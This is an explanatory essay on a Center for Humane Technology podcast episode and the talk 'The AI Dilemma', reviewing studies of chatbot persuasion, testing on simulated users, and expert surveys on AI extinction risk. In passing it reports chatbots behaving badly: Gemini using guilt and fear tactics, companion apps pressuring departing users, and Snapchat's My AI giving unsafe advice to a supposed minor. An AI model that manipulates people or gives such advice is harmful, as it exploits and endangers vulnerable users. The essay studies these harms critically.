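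Facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and prompting for facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to get its supporters to vote than by using them on its opponents.

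"Compel" is too strong a word for what chatbots do to voters. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, which had 2,306 participants, the chatbots slightly strengthened supporters' views and had a larger effect on opponents, even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, not votes. A more explicit warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people were randomly assigned to read a general caution before the conversation, which gave them some protection.

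Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked with AI or human experts five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, and a synthetic relationship would involve them daily. These experiments tested only brief conversations between strangers, so they don't settle the hosts' central case.

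None of the experiments here compared a chatbot with a social media feed. The closest comparison is with adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. However, the chatbots had several turns to persuade people, and the participants were paid to take part. The study also found that prompting GPT models to use facts made them less persuasive, so the advice to use more information doesn't suit every model.

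A chatbot probably persuades better per encounter than a post or an advert. But total influence also depends on how many encounters people have, and a feed can reach people without their agreeing to a debate. "Way more powerful" is a fair description of a conversation that someone agrees to have, but it is unproven for AI's influence on the public as a whole.

### Testing on simulated people

The Center's most original proposal is to have "synthetic humans" form relationships with a new AI first, observe the effects over time, and release the AI to real people only if it proves safe. The synthetic humans would be language models prompted to answer as particular kinds of people would. This would let researchers run tests that no ethics board would allow on real people, such as giving a dangerous chatbot to suicidal teenagers to measure the harm.

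The Center recommends one paper on the technique, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used real participants' answers to American surveys to write short first-person backstories for GPT-3. A backstory might describe its narrator as a young, white, conservative man who strongly supports the Republicans, and end with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers then recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name.

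The backstories correct for the mix of people who write on the internet. Suppose that 60% of young people and 40% of older people favour a policy, and that young people wrote 80% of the training text. A model that reflects the text as a whole will put support at 56%. If the two groups are equally large in the population, the true figure is 50%. The researchers avoid this error by taking the backstories, B, from a representative survey and averaging the model's predicted votes, V, over them:

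P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

This works only if P(V | B), the model's prediction for each kind of person, is accurate. For presidential votes it was often close:

| Election | Republican share in the survey | Republican share from GPT-3 | Simulated votes that matched the real person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 result. The correlation between simulated and real votes was between 0.90 and 0.94, on a measure designed for yes-or-no answers.

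Much of this success came from easy cases, because the backstories included party allegiance. Matches reached 97% for strong partisans but fell to 53% among independents in 2020, little better than chance. That is a serious weakness for a safety test, which needs to be right about people who are undecided or easily influenced.

Argyle and colleagues ran two other comparisons. In the first, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters, and human judges thought people had written 61.2% of its lists and 61.7% of the human-written lists. In the second, the researchers gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. The relationships between answers closely resembled those in the real data. The researchers did not claim to simulate any specific individual, and they warned that the same method could help people target groups for manipulation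 and fraud.

### Later criticism and use

Newer models write better but aren't necessarily better stand-ins for people. James Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's simulated respondents gave roughly the right average opinions but varied too little, and that the same prompt produced different results a few months later. Fine-tuning is a likely cause of the missing variety. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports that it reduces the diversity of models' concepts. The GPT-3 used in the original experiment had much less fine-tuning than a modern chatbot.

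Groups of simulated people also agree more than real groups do, according to *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026). *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) warns that simulated societies are too well behaved. Tests on reasonable, sociable simulated users would be a poor guide to how a chatbot affects someone isolated or obsessive.

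Developers and researchers now use simulated users anyway, mostly to test chatbots. GPT-4o played the user in the study that found companion apps pressuring people who said goodbye. In Petri, an open-source testing tool Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the user and another grades the conversation. These tests don't need a perfect simulation. If a chatbot encourages self-harm when a simulated teenager mentions it, the developer has found a fault, whatever the simulated teenager does next.

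Even so, an unrealistic simulated user can distort the result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, 30.3% of its replies in real conversations about public policy contained one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both rates were higher with simulated users, probably because these behaved differently from real ones.

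Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Counting bad behaviour in simulated conversations therefore can't replace measuring the effects on real people.

The technique can also serve the opposite purpose. The method in the earlier table that chose replies for their persuasiveness used a kind of simulated listener, a model trained on 56,283 real conversations to predict how much each possible reply would persuade someone. A company could train a similar model to predict which reply will keep a user talking, and use it to maximise engagement.

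### Harm that builds over months

Survey answers are a weak basis for the test that the Center wanted because they show how people with different backgrounds differ at one moment. Harm from a relationship with a chatbot develops in one person over time, and depends on what the chatbot wrote last week, whether the person slept, and whether a friend called. A simulated person's sleep and friends exist only as text. Its loneliness in the tenth week is whatever the model predicts should come next in the story, and the model learned partly from novels and films about people who fall in love with machines.

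Small errors also add up. If a simulation overstated the growth of loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations a week, no survey comparison would detect it. After 26 weeks the error would be 0.26 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.10 that researchers measured when regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks. A simulation that understated the growth could make a harmful product look safe.

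Researchers could check a simulation against the month-long trials that now exist. They would give it each participant's starting answers, run the same daily conversations, and see whether the simulated participants changed as the real ones did, including those who came to want the AI more while liking it less. The model would have to predate the trial's publication, or it might repeat results from its training data. Success with adults over four weeks would justify some confidence in simulations of similar adults over similar periods, but not of a 14-year-old over ten months.

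## From the episode to "The AI Dilemma" and later advocacy

On 9 March 2023, three weeks after the episode came out, Harris and Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called "The AI Dilemma". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. The Center for Humane Technology released a recording as episode 65 of its podcast on 24 March, and a few episodes later it counted over 1.6 million views on YouTube.

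The talk was more than a longer version of "Synthetic Humanity". According to The Singju Post's transcript of a later podcast, Harris said that he and Raskin had interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" in January 2023 and turned the results into a presentation. So they had started work on it before the episode came out. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the web page for the talk, says they showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

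The only documented link between the episode and the talk is that the podcast notes for Harris and Raskin's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) recommend "Synthetic Humanity" to listeners. Neither host mentions the episode in the talk, so the other connections are only resemblances, though close ones. A theme that seems new in the talk may also have come up in the episode but not in the Center's summary of it.

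### From synthetic relationships to a "race to intimacy"

The parallel with social media became the frame for the whole talk. Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software was already predicting which post would keep each person scrolling. Raskin called this software "curation AI" and the new language models, the second contact, "creation AI". Harris thought humanity had lost in the first contact, because maximising engagement caused addiction and polarisation that nobody had intended, and by the time people noticed, politics and journalism depended on the platforms.

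The episode's discussion of synthetic relationships became the "race to intimacy" in "The AI Dilemma". Raskin predicted that whichever chatbot held "that primary intimate relationship in your life" would win, and Harris named Replika as a company already competing. The argument is almost unchanged from the episode, but it takes up only a minute or two of the talk. Harris told the audience to notice that he and Raskin had "not been talking about chatbots", meaning that the race among companies mattered more than any one product.

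Raskin returned to persuasion with "AlphaPersuade", a hypothetical system modelled on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. Two AIs each receive a secret topic, and each tries to get the other to say positive things about its topic. Training reinforces the winner's methods, and the AIs play again, millions of times. Raskin said this was possible with existing technology and that the resulting system would be more persuasive than any known human.

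The scoring is the weak point. The rules of Go determine who wins, but a high score in Raskin's game means that an AI is good at persuading another AI, and the same tactics may not work on people. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues later showed that AI could beat champion debaters at changing people's minds, but largely by writing more and faster.

AlphaPersuade also resembles the episode's proposal to test chatbots on simulated people, but its purpose is the opposite. Harris and Raskin don't mention the proposal in the talk, though Raskin did carry out a small version of it by hand. He posed as a 13-year-old girl on Snapchat, whose new chatbot, My AI, ran on OpenAI's technology, and wrote that a man 18 years older was taking her on a trip out of state. The chatbot replied that it sounded like fun. When he asked how to make her first sexual experience special, it advised waiting until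 she was ready, then suggested candles or music. One conversation can't show how often the chatbot failed like this, but Snap should have caught the fault before release.

The talk also gave less attention to AI's benefits. In its summary of the episode, the Center had promised better medicines and faster progress in materials science, molecular biology and robotics. In the talk, Raskin mentioned a Spanish tutor he had made with ChatGPT, and Harris ended with medical discoveries and organisms or materials that could "eat microplastics". In between, they mostly presented the benefits as a friendly face with a monster behind it.

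### Voices, elections and speed

Much of the new material was about identity. Raskin played a recording in which a computer continued someone's speech after hearing three seconds of it. He also described a scammer who records a child's voice and then calls the parents to ask for a social security number. He predicted that 2023 would be "the year that all content-based verification breaks".

The danger was real, as the journalist Joseph Cox had shown that February by using a cloned voice to get into his own bank account. But "all" was far too strong, because a cloned voice makes one check less reliable and a bank can add others.

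Raskin made a more dramatic prediction about politics, that "2024 will be the last human election." He meant that people would still stand as candidates, but the side with more computing power would win by testing messages on the whole population and running bots that befriend voters for years. He added that "loneliness becomes the largest national security threat," applying the episode's theory of influence to a country.

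The 2024 elections can't show whether Raskin was right, because he was predicting what would come after them. The persuasion experiments do count against the claim about computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in pre-training. At that rate, a campaign with a hundredfold advantage would gain about 3.2 points per conversation, though nobody has tested a bot that befriends a voter for six years.

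Harris also showed how quickly companies were releasing these systems. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Microsoft had just put Bing's chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar, and Snapchat had added My AI because, Harris argued, it would otherwise lose to companies that added chatbots. He left out that My AI was then available only to paying subscribers, but Snap opened it to everyone in April, which tends to support his point.

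### The technical claims

The talk describes the technology in a livelier but less careful way than the episode summary does. Raskin said that as models grow they suddenly gain abilities, such as arithmetic, and that nobody can predict when. A month later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, and researchers count only perfect answers, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 59%, which looks like a leap. A user who needs the whole answer does experience a leap, but someone tracking accuracy on individual digits could have predicted it.

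Raskin also said that GPT had developed "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others are thinking, at almost the level of a nine-year-old. His claim matches a paper that the psychologist Michal Kosinski had released in February. Kosinski gave models stories, such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and asked what someone who read the label would believe was inside. Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist, replied within weeks that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. When he made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person would believe the label. The test scores were real, but comparing them with a child's age was misleading.

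Harris was most wrong when he said there was "no research" on aligning AI in the longer term. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published work in 2022 on supervising models that might outperform their supervisors. This work was preliminary, and Harris could fairly have called it inadequate.

The hosts' claims about speed were better supported. Raskin cited professional forecasters who in 2021 expected AI to reach 52% on a test of competition mathematics within four years, but it passed 50% in less than one. People who took the talk's warning about rapid progress seriously in 2023 were better prepared for the theorem-proving models of 2026 than those who dismissed it as hype.

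That spring Harris and Raskin released an episode rebutting five "AI myths" that they thought the talk's audience had picked up. The Center for Humane Technology didn't address the criticism of the talk's most famous number in its notes for the episode.

### Half of AI researchers

Harris introduced that number near the start, saying that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. He compared it to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing.

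It was an odd choice, because minutes later he and Raskin said they were not there to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", their name for a superhuman AI that escapes control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The survey figure is about that scenario and has little bearing on scams, lonely teenagers or elections.

The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The research group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. Harris left out the second half of that phrase, which covers outcomes where people survive but lose power.

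Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, pointed out that only 162 people, 4% of those contacted, had answered this question. Of those, 81 gave 10% or more. A New York Times essay that Harris and Raskin wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrongly attributed the answers to over 700 people, roughly the number who answered any part of the survey. Sundin also noted that a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, had a median answer of only 5%.

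The 4% figure is accurate but misleading. Grace, who led the surveys, explains in *FAQ*, a defence of them, that the software showed many questions to only a random fraction of respondents. Most people did not answer the control question because they never saw it. Showing a question to a random subset makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

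The 83% who never replied are a bigger problem. If none of them would have given 10% or more, the true share would be about 9%, and if all of them would have, about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't exclude them. A larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%, offers some help. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the results of both:

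| What respondents estimated | Year | Answers | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 50% |
| The same | 2023 | 661 | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2022 | 559 | 48% |
| The same | 2023 | 2,704 | 38% |

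The figure is better supported than Sundin's headline suggests. It was almost the same when four times as many people answered, and even in 2022, a question with 559 responses gave 48%. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so that median wasn't caused by people already worried about AI being more likely to take the survey.

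But the researchers' guesses aren't very coherent. Extinction from a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet in 2022 the median estimate for it was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that this might be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. On average, the 2022 respondents also thought an extremely good outcome was more likely (24%) than an extremely bad one (14%).

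Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most, though more mentioned control or alignment. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

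Estimates also depend on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to study it.

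More recent figures have not settled the matter. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

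The plane comparison fails mainly because aircraft engineers have test flights and crash records, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Harris could have said that about half of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power, which would still have been alarming.

### The agency that Lieu proposed

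In its summary of the episode, the Center backed an AI safety agency "as Congressman Ted Lieu recently proposed". Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, had argued in The New York Times on 23 January 2023 that Congress could not write a law for every use of AI, whereas an agency would have expert staff and could reverse its mistakes more quickly. He expected Congress to resist, so he proposed starting with a commission to work out how the agency should operate.

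That June he introduced the National AI Commission Act with Ken Buck, a Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a fellow Democrat. It would have created a 20-member commission, with each party choosing half. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. By then Lieu had co-chaired a House task force on AI, whose December 2024 report favoured leaving regulation to existing agencies, each in its own sector, which was nearly the opposite of his original plan.

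The executive branch set up an AI Safety Institute inside the government's standards agency in late 2023. The institute tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to license models or stop their release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the federal government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both had already been released, whereas a regulator of the kind Lieu described could have examined them beforehand. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

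### What Harris and Raskin asked for next

In the talk, Harris and Raskin asked for slower public deployment of language models while research continued. They wanted companies to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug makers must. Raskin also relayed proposals that companies check who is getting access to a model, as banks check their customers, and that they pay for the damage if a model leaks and someone misuses it. Neither speaker mentioned Lieu's agency.

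Harris and Raskin answered the objection that China would overtake a slower America by saying that Chinese developers copied American models, especially open ones, and that the Chinese government distrusted chatbots too much to release them to the public. The second claim was soon outdated, because China approved several chatbots for public use in August 2023. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was releasing a leading open model, so withholding American models would do less to slow China.

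Later that March, Harris and Raskin signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter went further than the talk, in which Harris had said that slowing deployment was "not about stopping the research". The pause did not happen. In September, Harris spoke at a closed Senate forum on AI, alongside the heads of the largest technology companies.

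The idea of liability lasted longer. It needs no new agency, because courts already hear claims over defective products. In 2024 the Center published a policy framework that would treat AI systems as products and hold developers responsible for foreseeable harm.

### Intimacy in the consulting room and in court

Meanwhile, the Center for Humane Technology returned to the subject of relationships in August with *Esther Perel on Artificial Intimacy* (2023), in which Harris talked with Perel, a psychotherapist known for her work on couples. Her "other AI" is artificial intimacy, which includes dating apps and online friendships as well as chatbots. She was less concerned about persuasion than about people getting used to less from their relationships. In her view, someone with a thousand virtual friends may have nobody to pick up a package, and people who avoid the friction of real relationships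 don't learn to notice what others need.

Another argument on the page is that clients of therapy chatbots are often pleased but receive less effective care, and may lower their expectations to fit the machine. The page cites no study for this. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Dartmouth researchers found that symptoms of depression fell more among people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot the researchers had built, than among people on a waiting list. This is evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can be better than nothing, but not that it is as good as a therapist.

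The Center's move toward litigation also began in 2023. Its *Your Undivided Attention* page describes episode 72, with the lawyer Laura Marquez-Garrett, as a look at what lawsuits against social media companies could teach people writing AI laws. Her firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, later helped Sewell Setzer's mother sue Character.AI, and the Center for Humane Technology advised on the case. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for that purpose, a legal theory the Center for Humane Technology had been promoting. The case was settled without a verdict. The Center also gave technical support in the lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed against OpenAI in August 2025. That case concerned ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, so the Center's campaign now extended beyond apps sold as companions.

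By 2025 the Center for Humane Technology was describing the problem more precisely. In *Echo Chambers of One*, its executive director, Daniel Barcay, said that the race for attention had become a race "for our affection and even our intimacy". But he didn't think companies had to intend this. He suggested that a model trained to continue text infers what sort of character the user wants and plays it, like an actor in an improvised scene.

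His guests were Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn, two of the MIT researchers behind the month-long ChatGPT trial. Maes wanted benchmarks that measure whether a chatbot leads people towards others or away from them, an idea similar to the episode's test on simulated people but more practical. She also said OpenAI had found that only a very small share of people talked to ChatGPT as a lover or closest friend. Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which people used the same chatbot after hearing that it was caring, manipulative or just computer code. What they heard changed how they talked to it and how it answered, so a company's advertising can change how its chatbot behaves.

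Barcay raised a problem that better design alone can't solve. People may wish they wanted a chatbot that challenges them but choose one that flatters them, and the flattering one may win in a competitive market. Pataranutaporn answered that technology follows the incentives of the society around it, so the remedy has to include regulation and civic education.

Harris's most visible appearance of 2026 concerned AI, the other half of the Center's agenda. He is interviewed in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and asks AI's builders and critics what kind of world his child will live in. Harris says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school.
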